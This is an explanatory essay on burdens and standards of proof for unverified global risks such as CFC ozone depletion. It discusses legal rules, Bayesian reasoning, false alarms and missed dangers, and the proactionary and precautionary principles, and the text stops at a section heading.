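# Who should bear the burden of proof when scientists warn of unverified global risks

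## What is a burden of proof, and when is a global risk unverified?

In 1975 manufacturers, scientists and regulators in the United States disagreed about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used as propellants in many spray cans. A year earlier, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland had argued that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Clark Coffman of DuPont, a maker of CFCs, told the Nevada Legislature that such a loss was possible but unproven, and that the question needed two to three more years of study. Rowland told the industry that it had no data to show that the releases were safe.

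Both men were right about the evidence, but neither remark settles what to do about the cans. That requires a rule for what to do when the evidence is insufficient. The burden of proof is the duty to supply enough evidence for a claim. If the side with that duty fails to meet it, the other side prevails. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. The default is what people believe or do if nobody meets the burden.

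### Burden, standard and default

Courts and drug regulators combine these in different ways.

| Setting | Who carries the burden | Standard of proof | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal |
| Civil trial | The person who brings the claim | More likely than not | The claim fails |
| Approval of a new drug | The manufacturer | Controlled trials showing that the drug works and is acceptably safe | The drug stays off the market |

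The trial rules described here are Anglo-American. Legal systems do not all share one approach to evidence and proof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*. Criminal and civil courts both put the burden on the accuser, but criminal courts set a higher standard of proof, so the same evidence can be too weak to convict someone and still win a claim for damages. In drug approval, the burden falls instead on the party that wants to introduce something new. The burden can also fall on different parties within one trial, since the prosecution has to prove the crime but a defendant who pleads insanity often has to prove the insanity.

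These choices are easy to conflate. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, reports that the chemical industry held that CFCs must count as innocent until conclusively proven guilty. This position adopts the criminal court's burden of proof and default, with a standard of proof at least as strict. A regulator could accept only part of it, for instance by leaving the burden on the critics but requiring them to show only that harm was more likely than not.

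The default, which determines what happens to a product during a dispute, must be chosen separately because disputes take years. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began removing the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin from use early in 1971. To suspend manufacture immediately, it had to prove an "imminent hazard" to human health, and according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *1974 Developments Underscore Need for Altered Standard of Proof in Public Health* (1975), the agency did not feel able to do so for another three years. A rule with the same burden and standard, but with a halt to production as the interim default, would have stopped manufacture in 1971 and let it resume if the agency's case failed.

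The vocabulary of burden of proof comes from Roman law. One Roman maxim places the burden on the person who lays charges, and another places it on the person who affirms something rather than the person who denies it. Philosophers applied the idea to ordinary argument, where someone who challenges an accepted view normally owes reasons for the challenge. This works well enough when it is clear who is affirming what, but in the CFC dispute it was not. "These gases will damage the ozone layer" and "these gases are safe to release" are both affirmations, and each side could present itself as merely doubting the other. Most denials can be reworded as affirmations, so the maxim cannot settle who bears the burden without some further reason for favouring one side.

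A burden of proof is also not evidence. Logicians call it an "argument from ignorance" to treat a claim as true because nobody has disproved it, or as false because nobody has proved it. People make this mistake when they conclude that something is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous, or dangerous because nobody has shown it to be safe. A court that acquits for lack of proof is following its default, not finding that the defendant is innocent.

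### How the burden passes from one side to the other

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production, also called the burden of going forward, is the duty to supply enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. The burden of persuasion normally stays with one party for the whole trial, but the burden of production can move back and forth. If the plaintiff produces a credible case, the defendant has to answer it, and if the answer is good, the plaintiff has to respond. Someone who says that "the burden has shifted" may mean only that the other side must now produce evidence, which is a much weaker claim than that the other side will lose unless it wins the argument.

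Schulz describes a bill before the US Congress in 1975 that relied on this division. In certain environmental health cases, critics of a substance would first have had to meet a low standard by showing that its use raised a possibility of harm that was "not negligible". The court would then have presumed a threat to public health, and the party being challenged would have had to rebut that presumption. Critics would still have needed to produce evidence, but not to prove harm. Schulz thought the bill was unlikely to pass because industry strongly opposed it.

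Scientific disputes have no judge to assign the burden of proof, and participants often argue about who bears it, a habit philosophers have nicknamed "burden tennis". Sometimes research rests on an unstated assumption about who bears the burden. According to *The Bias of Science*, the chemist Harold Johnston's work on supersonic aircraft and the ozone layer rested from the start on the assumption that those who called the aircraft safe had to prove it, so Johnston needed to show only some small possibility of danger. A conventional statistical test tends to put the burden on those who warn of danger, because it starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, which is kept unless the data count strongly enough against it.

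### Believing, investigating and acting

A warning raises three questions: whether to believe it, whether to investigate it, and whether to do anything about the danger. People often answer one and assume they have answered the others.

Belief can come in degrees, but action is usually a choice between two options. Someone may think a danger 30% likely without declaring it proved or disproved, while a factory either releases a gas or does not. Investigation tends to cost far less than restriction, which is a good reason to demand less evidence before starting it. In the CFC case, the federal research programme came to about $14 million in the 1975 financial year, while industry representatives valued aerosol products with CFC propellants at about $2 billion of the gross national product. A hypothesis can easily be strong enough to justify spending millions on research but too weak to justify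 putting those products at risk.

The figures come from *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a report by the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, a group of US agencies. The group treated belief, research and regulation as separate questions. It found that no one had seriously challenged the theory, though direct atmospheric measurements could not yet support it. Its first research priority was to measure chlorine in the stratosphere. It proposed that agencies begin work on restrictions if a separate study by the National Academy of Sciences agreed with its assessment.

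An expert can apply two standards of proof to the same evidence. When the Reserve Mining Company was discharging waste containing asbestos into Lake Superior, the source of Duluth's drinking water, a federal judge appointed Arnold Brown, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, as an impartial witness. As Schulz recounts, Brown testified that the evidence did not meet a scientist's standard of statistical probability. Speaking as a physician, he said he was convinced that asbestos fibres can cause cancer and that they should not be in the water. These statements do not contradict each other, because the first concerned what a scientist may assert and the second concerned what a community should drink. Schulz argues that courts, as practical decision-makers, should not adopt the scientific standard, because scientists treat every theory as provisional and a court that waited for conclusive proof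 would wait forever. That seems right, but it does not establish which lower standard courts should use.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Whoever decides on a precaution can go wrong in two ways.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| People take the precaution | Justified precaution | False alarm |
| People do not take it | Missed danger | Justified inaction |

A false alarm (a false positive, or Type I error) means acting against a danger that is not real. A missed danger (a false negative, or Type II error) means failing to act against a real one. This numbering assumes that the null hypothesis is "no danger". If a test instead assumed danger and required evidence of safety, the two numbers would swap, but the mistakes and the people they harm would be the same.

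For a given body of evidence, requiring stronger proof from those who warn of a danger leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Only better evidence can reduce both. The standard of proof in criminal trials reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The same preference may not suit decisions about a chemical or a technology, where a missed danger may injure far more people than a false alarm does.

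People who take a precaution may never find out which cell of the table they were in, because the harm does not occur either when the precaution works or when there was never any danger.

### When absence of evidence counts

In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reported that CFC manufacturers had argued there was no proof of damage to the ozone layer. A lack of proof is reassuring only to the extent that the available measurements would have revealed the damage.

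Suppose that before a search someone gives a danger probability *p*. Let *d* be the chance that the search turns up a sign of the danger if it is real, and *f* the chance that the search turns up a misleading sign if it is not. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of danger:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a danger has a 50% probability before a search, and the search has a 5% chance of showing signs of danger when there is none. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting a real danger, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 10%. If it had only a 10% chance, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 49%, so the search provides almost no evidence against the danger.

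The ozone measurements of 1975 were close to the second case. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere estimated that CFCs had so far reduced average ozone by between 0.5 and 1%, and possibly by as much as 2%. Ozone varies so much naturally that scientists could have attributed a change to human activity with reasonable statistical confidence only if average ozone had fallen by 5 to 10% for several years. The predicted loss was therefore too small to distinguish from natural variation. For the same reason, a measured fall of that size could not confirm the theory. Measurements did show a fall of roughly 1 to 2% since 1970, about the size of the predicted effect, but the task force attributed it mainly to natural variation, as it did a rise of 5 to 10% between 1955 and 1970.

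Finding no evidence of a danger cannot count in favour of the danger either, if finding evidence would have. During the Second World War Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, treated the absence of sabotage on the West Coast as a sign that saboteurs were biding their time. But sabotage is more likely where there are saboteurs, so its absence must make their presence at least slightly less probable.

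In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes that the value of missing evidence depends only on the chance of detection. Researchers who study the deep past use missing evidence even though they seldom had a high expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, such as assumptions about what would have survived. That is a good reason to look harder at a missing signal, but a much weaker reason to stop worrying about the danger. A regulator who has to decide now still needs to know how likely the search was to succeed.

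### What makes a risk unverified, and what makes it hard to test

An unverified risk is a danger that people infer from theory, models or partial evidence before anyone has observed the harm. The term covers well-supported warnings as well as idle ones. By the summer of 1975, according to Schulz, atmospheric measurements had confirmed every link in the CFC theory except two: the breakdown of the gases into free chlorine in the stratosphere, and substantial destruction of ozone. Laboratory experiments supported both, but the risk was still unverified. Food poisoning and unguarded machinery are different, because the injuries show that there is a problem.

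Many unverified risks are fairly easy to test. Engineers can load a bridge before it opens, and a drug company can start by testing on animals and a few volunteers. A hard-to-test risk is an unverified risk whose decisive test is impossible, too slow or itself dangerous. Several features can make a risk hard to test, and they often occur together.

One is delay. In the CFC case, the task force expected ozone to keep falling for about a decade even if all releases stopped, because gas already in the lower atmosphere would still be rising. By the time anyone could measure the harm, much more would follow even if releases stopped then. Delay also separates those who benefit from those who are harmed. The people using spray cans in 1975 would overlap only partly with the people at greatest risk 10 to 40 years later, and hardly at all with those affected after a century.

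Delay does more harm when the damage is hard to reverse. If damage reverses quickly, people can wait for proof and then correct the mistake. The task force expected some ozone reduction to persist for a century or more after releases ended, which was close to permanent for anyone alive at the time. People who wait to observe such damage before acting lose the chance to prevent it.

Researchers also have no control group. A medical trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not, but there is no second Earth without CFCs to compare with ours. Researchers have to work out what the atmosphere would have done without CFCs and separate a small human effect from large natural swings. At middle latitudes, ozone varied by about 10% from day to day in winter and by 25% between seasons. Models, laboratory work and past records can substitute for a control group, but each relies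 on assumptions that a critic can dispute.

Finally, some tests could cause the harm they are meant to investigate. Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might produce after a nuclear war, and a full-scale test would require such a war. Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and releasing one to find out whether it would spread might cause a disaster. Researchers can safely study parts of such dangers, but someone then has to judge whether the results apply to the danger as a whole.

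When a risk is hard to test, who carries the burden of proof can decide the outcome. If critics must show observed harm before anyone acts, they cannot succeed until it is too late to prevent that harm. Makers cannot succeed either, however safe their product is, if they must show by direct test that it will not damage the planet over the next hundred years.

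## Why might the burden fall on those who give the warning?

People who would place the burden on those who warn usually give four reasons: those who warn are making a claim, nobody can prove complete safety, precautions do harm of their own, and many warnings turn out to be wrong. Answering one of these reasons does not answer the others.

### Whoever makes a claim must support it

The Roman maxim that the burden of proof lies on the person making a claim has a practical justification. Someone can invent a danger in a minute that can take years to investigate, so if others had to disprove every unsupported warning, anyone could hold up a laboratory or a factory indefinitely. The journalist Christopher Hitchens held that "what may be asserted without evidence may be dismissed without evidence", a rule now called Hitchens's razor.

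The razor applies only to claims with no evidence. Molina and Rowland had laboratory chemistry and a mechanism to support their warning, and most serious warnings of global danger come with at least a theory. Critics therefore have to say how much support is enough. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, has asked people who warn about advanced AI for a formal model. The astronomer Carl Sagan's more general answer was that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

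Bayes' theorem gives Sagan's rule a precise meaning. The odds on a danger after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not:

odds after = odds before × *P*(evidence | danger) / *P*(evidence | no danger)

Suppose a laboratory result is 20 times more probable if a chemical is harmful than if it is harmless. A chemist obtains this result for a solvent that resembles several known poisons and that experts had thought 20% likely to be harmful (odds of 1 to 4). The odds become 20 to 4, a probability of about 83%. Another chemist obtains the same result for a substance that experts had given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The odds become 20 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. To raise that probability to 83%, the result would have to be about 50,000 times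 more probable if the substance were harmful than if it were harmless.

On this reading, "extraordinary" means improbable beforehand, not frightening. A forecast of worldwide harm can sound extraordinary because of the stakes while relying on fairly ordinary chemistry. Worldwide disasters are rare, so it is fair to consider such a forecast unlikely when nothing else is known about it, but a plausible mechanism makes it more likely even before anyone has measured any damage. Sagan's rule also concerns belief rather than action, and a 0.2% chance of a very large harm might still justify a cheap precaution. However, giving weight to ever smaller chances of ever larger harms leads to the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

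The usual reply to the maxim that whoever asserts must prove is that "this is safe" is also an assertion, as in the CFC dispute. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, imagine a handyman whose ladder is too short to reach a householder's gutters. The householder offers his ladder and says it is safe. Under this maxim, the householder has to show that the ladder will hold. A company that sells a spray can to the public is in much the same position. However, assertion does not seem to create the burden. Thomson (1997) points to arguments in which both sides make claims but only one bears a burden.

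Dare and Kingsbury reject a weaker rule, that a new claim needs more support than an established view. They think both carry the same burden, but people who hold the established view can often meet it with evidence that others have already gathered. That evidence supports a product's safety only if it concerns the danger in question. By 1974, decades of safe use had provided good evidence that CFCs did not poison people in kitchens, but this had no bearing on whether they harmed the stratosphere.

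People who treat the established view as a default in its own right can ignore good evidence for years. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, but the Australian Gastroenterology Society refused Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of only eight it turned down out of 67. A controlled trial supported the two researchers in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury partly defend the doctors, because the old treatment healed about 95% of cases within weeks and had few side effects. A doctor could therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before prescribing antibiotics than before accepting that a bacterium was involved.

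### Nobody can prove complete safety

One injury is enough to show that a product can do harm, but showing that it is completely safe would require ruling out every kind of harm, to every user, for as long as anyone uses it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes a substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans only if there is strong evidence that it does not cause cancer. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner reported that only one substance had ever received that classification.

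Proving that a product is safe is difficult partly because no trial can rule out every possible injury rate. If a product injures a fraction *r* of its users, the chance that *n* users all escape injury is (1 − *r*)^*n*. When *n* is large, this chance is 5% if *r* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no injuries therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above 1 in 1,000. A trial of 30,000 people with no injuries lowers that limit to 1 in 10,000.

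Food irradiation shows how a demand for proof of safety can be impossible to meet, however safe the product is. Producers treat food with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria, and the radiation creates small amounts of new compounds. Scientists at first thought they should test these compounds like food additives, by isolating each one and feeding it to laboratory animals, but there were too many to isolate and purify. Researchers then tried to build in a safety margin by irradiating the animals' food at very high doses, but the animals refused to eat it.

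Regulators avoided this problem by applying a stated standard instead of requiring complete proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved doses of up to 1 kilogray because the new compounds would be too dilute to matter. In 1981, the World Health Organization reviewed the studies of doses below 10 kilograys, judged the food safe, and concluded that virtually all the new compounds also occur naturally in food or form during cooking. Each body set a dose limit and asked whether food within that limit was acceptably safe, without claiming that irradiated food could never hurt anyone.

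The impossibility of complete proof is a good reason not to demand zero risk, but it doesn't settle whether makers should have to meet a lower standard. Those who warn can't completely prove a danger either. People who defended CFCs as "presumed innocent" wanted conclusive proof of guilt from critics, a standard just as hard to meet.

A stated standard is harder to design for a global hazard. The 3/*n* calculation works because thousands of people can try a product separately. A gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere allows only one trial, and with *n* = 1 the original equation gives an upper limit of 95% on the probability of harm. Makers would have to rely on models and laboratory work, as their critics do.

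### Precaution has costs of its own

A ban on a harmless product deprives people of its benefits. The philosopher Max More put this concern at the centre of his "proactionary principle". In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) offered it as a replacement for the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protection before anyone has proved a danger. According to Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity and the burden of proof "therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". Under the principle, decision-makers should count the opportunities lost to a restriction as well as its direct costs. A comment on the economics website Econlib (2007) adds that people easily overlook such losses because they never see the progress that a restriction prevented.

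More is right that these lost benefits belong in the decision, but he needs another step to conclude that critics should bear the burden of proof. A regulator who has already weighed the lost benefits against the possible harm would count those benefits twice by also putting the burden on the critics. A defender of the principle could answer that politicians notice injured people more readily than missing inventions, so putting the burden on critics corrects a bias. That may be true of some governments, but it would need evidence, and when harms are slow or distant, politicians could easily overlook them more than the lost benefits.

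The proactionary principle also has rules for ranking threats. As Econlib quotes them, they put more certain threats ahead of less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent harms ahead of passing ones. The two rules give the same ranking for many products, but they conflict in the case of ozone loss in 1975, which was uncertain and would have lasted a century.

Precautions can create new dangers as well as forgo benefits. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that erring on the side of caution protects people only if certain assumptions hold, including that removing a hazard creates no significant new risk. In the late 1970s, US officials considered banning nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, because they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, and no other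 known preservative did everything they did.

The officials found a way to address both risks, as Hansen and Tickner describe. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds. The drawbacks of a total ban were a good argument against imposing one, but they did not show that critics had to prove their case before the department did anything.

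Some claims about the harm done by precaution are themselves doubtful. John Graham, a critic of precaution, argued that fear of nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 halted new plants in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already in trouble before the accident. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear projects and cancelled nine, largely because construction had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

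The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took the argument about costs further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn what is safe largely by trying things, so a rule that forbids any trial without a prior guarantee against error also stops them learning. The same technologies often bring both danger and protection, and the wealth and knowledge a society gains from its trials help it cope with dangers nobody foresaw. On this view, a society that insists on proof of safety in advance may end up less safe.

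The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows trial and error working. Officials feared the return of a virus like the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the government vaccinated about 40 million people. By mid-December health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease struck roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. A trial of 3,000 volunteers would almost certainly have missed that difference, but mass use revealed it within months, and the government suspended the campaign.

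The officials could do this because the harm appeared quickly, they could compare vaccinated people with others, and ending the injections stopped further exposure. Ozone loss had none of these features. A University of East Anglia article on the philosopher Rupert Read's work draws a related lesson from the financial crisis, in which lenders and regulators tolerated known risks in the housing market and the whole financial system came close to ruin. The article recommends keeping the effects of any risk local and putting the burden on those who want to take larger risks. Wildavsky's argument is strong where people can run many small trials and survive the failures, but it gives little support to a single trial that involves everyone.

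### Warnings can be mistaken or self-interested

Scientists who predict a disaster may gain attention and research money, and campaign groups may gain members. Self-interest is a reason to check a warning, but it does not show an outsider which side is right. Makers have interests too, usually larger ones. Dare and Kingsbury give the example of a car seller, who knows most about the car and has the clearest motive to keep quiet about its faults. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists to deny risks to the press, whether or not the risks were real.

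Hansen and Tickner looked for some evidence on how often warnings are wrong. Their chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases in which someone had alleged that a government regulated a danger that was not real. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk was not there. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then by national ones, and used individual studies only where there were no such reviews.

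| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Someone raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution involved a trade-off with another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks include ozone depletion and global warming, which critics had listed as false alarms. The four false alarms were the swine flu campaign, a US warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restricting a product.

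Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Their 88 cases came from people who already believed that regulators had overreacted, mostly from four works by such critics. One would expect such a list to contain many false alarms, so finding only four discredits it. Because the cases are not a sample of all precautionary regulation, they cannot show how common false alarms are overall. They also cannot show that false alarms are rarer than missed dangers, because nobody counted both from the same set of decisions.

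The result also depends on where the study itself puts the burden of proof, because it does not count a case with disputed evidence as a false alarm. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 of the 88 cases (about 5%) to 36 (41%). The study classed another 32 cases as either real risks or false alarms, and one in eight of those was a false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had been too quick to call risks real. In his view, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes, and such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

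The study is also a limited guide to whether warnings in general can be trusted, because it counts regulations and so leaves out mistaken warnings that no government acted on. One of these was the claim, which began with a 1998 study of 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but many British parents refused it and vaccination rates fell.

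Hansen and Tickner suggest that people can catch over-regulation quickly, and the swine flu campaign did end within a year. Restrictions on food irradiation lasted longer. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow the irradiation of spices until 1983. By one estimate, irradiating just 10% of American poultry could have saved up to $50 million a year. The loss to consumers was modest only because good hygiene offered another way to keep food safe. These cases are a reason to review precautions regularly and to prefer reversible ones, but they do not show that warnings in general deserve less trust than assurances of safety.

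### Is there any general rule?

Some philosophers doubt that any general rule can assign the burden. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, examines rules based on the form of a claim, degree of belief and consequences, and finds none helpful. The arguments for placing the burden on those who warn use all three kinds of rule. The maxim about assertion depends on form, Sagan's rule on degree of belief, and More's principle on consequences.

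James Cargile notes in *On the Burden of Proof* that the phrase originally referred to something a judge decided in a legal proceeding. For arguments outside court, the philosopher Heck (2013) admitted knowing no reasonable way to tell who should bear the burden. Heck (2017) suggested that disputes over it are usually about which view was more plausible to begin with. If so, the prior odds in Bayes' theorem already account for that difference, and adding a burden of proof would penalise the less plausible view twice.

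This scepticism is most convincing when the question is what to believe. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, observe that a court has to reach a practical decision, while people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower their confidence in a claim. A discussion may not need a threshold such as reasonable doubt, but a court does, and so does a regulator facing a possible global danger.

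Dare and Kingsbury make a similar distinction. They argue that when people want only the truth, both sides normally have to give reasons, and an uneven burden is legitimate only in special cases where it helps to uncover the truth. Which side bears the burden in those cases varies. Buyers of used cars have to look for faults because they have the motive to find them, while taxpayers have to prove their income because they hold the records. Aijaz and co-authors defend uneven burdens more broadly. They distinguish the support a belief needs from the duty to supply arguments in a discussion, and they hold that placing more of this duty on one side often helps even people who care only about the truth.

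The householder's ladder involves a practical decision. Dare and Kingsbury agree that the householder should have to show that the ladder is safe, though not because he made an assertion. A fall is much worse than an uncleaned gutter, and people who care more about avoiding one mistake than the other can reasonably place the burden of proof accordingly. By that reasoning, those who warn should carry the burden where a false alarm would be the worse mistake, as it might be with a vaccine that prevents a deadly disease, and makers should carry it where missing a danger would be worse.

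## Why might the burden fall on those who create the hazard?

A reversed burden of proof requires those who create a possible hazard to show that it is acceptably safe. Its supporters compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed dangers. They also argue that the creators know more about the hazard than the people they expose to it, and that the creators benefit while others bear the risk.

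### The maker has the evidence

In 1973 New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The judges closed the case in 1974 because France had promised to stop those tests, but they let New Zealand return if anything undermined the basis of their judgment. When France announced tests beneath the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa in 1995, New Zealand went back to the court because it feared that the explosions would crack the rock and release radioactive material into the sea.

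The judges rejected the request by 12 votes to 3. According to the United Nations' summary of the order, *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, the 1974 judgment depended on a promise about atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could have reopened the case. The majority therefore never decided who had to prove what about underground tests.

Judge Christopher Weeramantry did address that question, in a dissent that the International Court of Justice (1995) published with the order. He observed that a state complaining of environmental damage may struggle to prove it because the other side holds most of the information. France had allowed three limited scientific visits to Mururoa and none to Fangataufa, where the larger explosions took place. After one of these visits, the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau concluded that material could leak out within 100 to 300 years. France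 answered that Mururoa was less radioactive than Paris. A low reading was some evidence that little had leaked so far, but poor evidence that the rock would contain a by-product with a half-life of more than 20,000 years.

In Weeramantry's view, international law already recognised a reversed burden for threats to the environment, so the court could have presumed danger until France proved the tests safe. He cited a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, under which France and the United Kingdom could keep the option of dumping some radioactive waste at sea only if they reported studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. But his conclusion on New Zealand's request did not depend on reversing the burden. He left the burden on New Zealand, as is usual, asked only for a prima facie case (enough evidence to call for an answer), and found that it had supplied one.

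New Zealand had also asked, as a fallback, for a ruling that France must assess the environmental impact before testing. Weeramantry noted that if the tests were as safe as France claimed, an assessment confirming this would defeat New Zealand's case. Those with good evidence that their activity is safe usually have little to lose by sharing it, so a refusal is a mild reason for suspicion. France could cite military secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence, but a spray can manufacturer could not.

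The argument is weaker when makers are as ignorant as everyone else. DuPont knew how much CFC it sold, but the warning about the stratosphere came from two university chemists. In such cases makers still have money and access to the product. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who worries that a reversed burden could cause over-regulation but supports it because the person proposing an activity can best generate the information. This is a good reason to require makers to pay for tests, but it does not show that they should lose if the tests are inconclusive, so it supports a burden of production better than a burden of persuasion. Regulators also need not trust the maker's own results, since they can have an independent laboratory run the tests and bill the maker.

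### The maker gains and others carry the risk

Suppose a product would earn its maker $50 million and has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage around the world. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the gain. If the maker would pay for only 5% of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 million, so it would still expect to profit from selling the product.

The burden of proof also affects how much a company wants to find out whether its product is safe. If critics must prove harm, the company can keep earning while the question stays open, so it has little reason to fund research that might settle it. A company that must prove safety loses sales for as long as the doubt lasts. A government could instead make companies pay for damage afterwards, which often works for local accidents. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and it may no longer exist when a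 slow harm appears.

The case for placing the burden on those who create the hazard is stronger when the harm would be irreversible, because officials can lift a delay but cannot undo the damage. This is partly why some scientists have urged everyone not to create mirror organisms. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die while a useful drug awaits approval. Irreversibility therefore favours whichever option is easier to undo, which is not always the precaution.

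Consent is a different kind of reason, because it concerns what makers owe other people even when the expected benefits exceed the harm. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part and can leave, but nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole planet. People not yet born cannot consent, and Weeramantry thought the court should act as their trustee, as a domestic court does for an infant. Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because almost any industry exposes someone to some risk, and regulations also bind people who never agreed to them. A more modest version holds that those who expose others to a risk must justify it to a public body acting for the people exposed, which is roughly how drug and chemical laws already work.

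### What the precautionary principle requires

People who want to reverse the burden of proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, but its best-known official versions do not reverse it. The UN's Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro adopted one in 1992, and the UN climate convention of the same year contains another. A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin.

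| | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Climate convention, Article 3(3) | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Serious or irreversible damage | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment |
| Effect of uncertainty | "Shall not" be a reason to postpone measures | "Should not" be a reason to postpone measures | Measures "should be taken" despite it |
| Costs | Measures must be cost-effective | Measures should be cost-effective | No cost condition, but decision-makers must examine alternatives, including no action |
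| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |
| Legal status | Declaration, not binding in itself | Binding treaty | Statement by about 35 people |

Under the Rio text, a government can't refuse to limit a pesticide just because nobody has fully proved that it causes lasting damage to rivers. The government could still refuse because the likely damage was minor or the limit would cost too much. It could also leave the burden of proof on critics, as long as it didn't demand full certainty from them. The climate article goes further by calling for states to take precautionary measures, but it uses "should" throughout and doesn't specify who must prove what.

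The Wingspread Statement, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. Sunstein remarks that everything depends on what those with the burden must show, and the statement sets no standard for this. The maker of a pesticide might have to show that it is harmless, or only that it is safer than the alternatives.

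The text that shifts the burden is therefore the one without legal force. Lawyers also disagree about how far the principle binds states that have not written it into a treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it is a general principle of international law and helps oblige states to regulate AI, but they acknowledge that its exact content is still debated.

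According to Sunstein, the legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted the many formulations of the precautionary principle into four versions. The first resembles the Rio text. The second adds a margin of safety by limiting an activity to below the level at which harm has been found or predicted. The third requires those who create a potentially serious hazard to use the best available technology unless they show that there is no appreciable risk. The fourth bans the activity unless they show the same thing. The last two versions place the same burden of proof on those who create the hazard, but a ban is a much harsher default than a technology requirement.

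Some philosophers treat precaution as a rule about belief that gives evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. Critics reply that weighing evidence unequally will distort people's picture of the world. The critics seem right about ordinary research. A regulator can get most of the same protection by estimating the danger as accurately as possible and then acting at a lower probability of harm.

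### Where the law already reverses the burden

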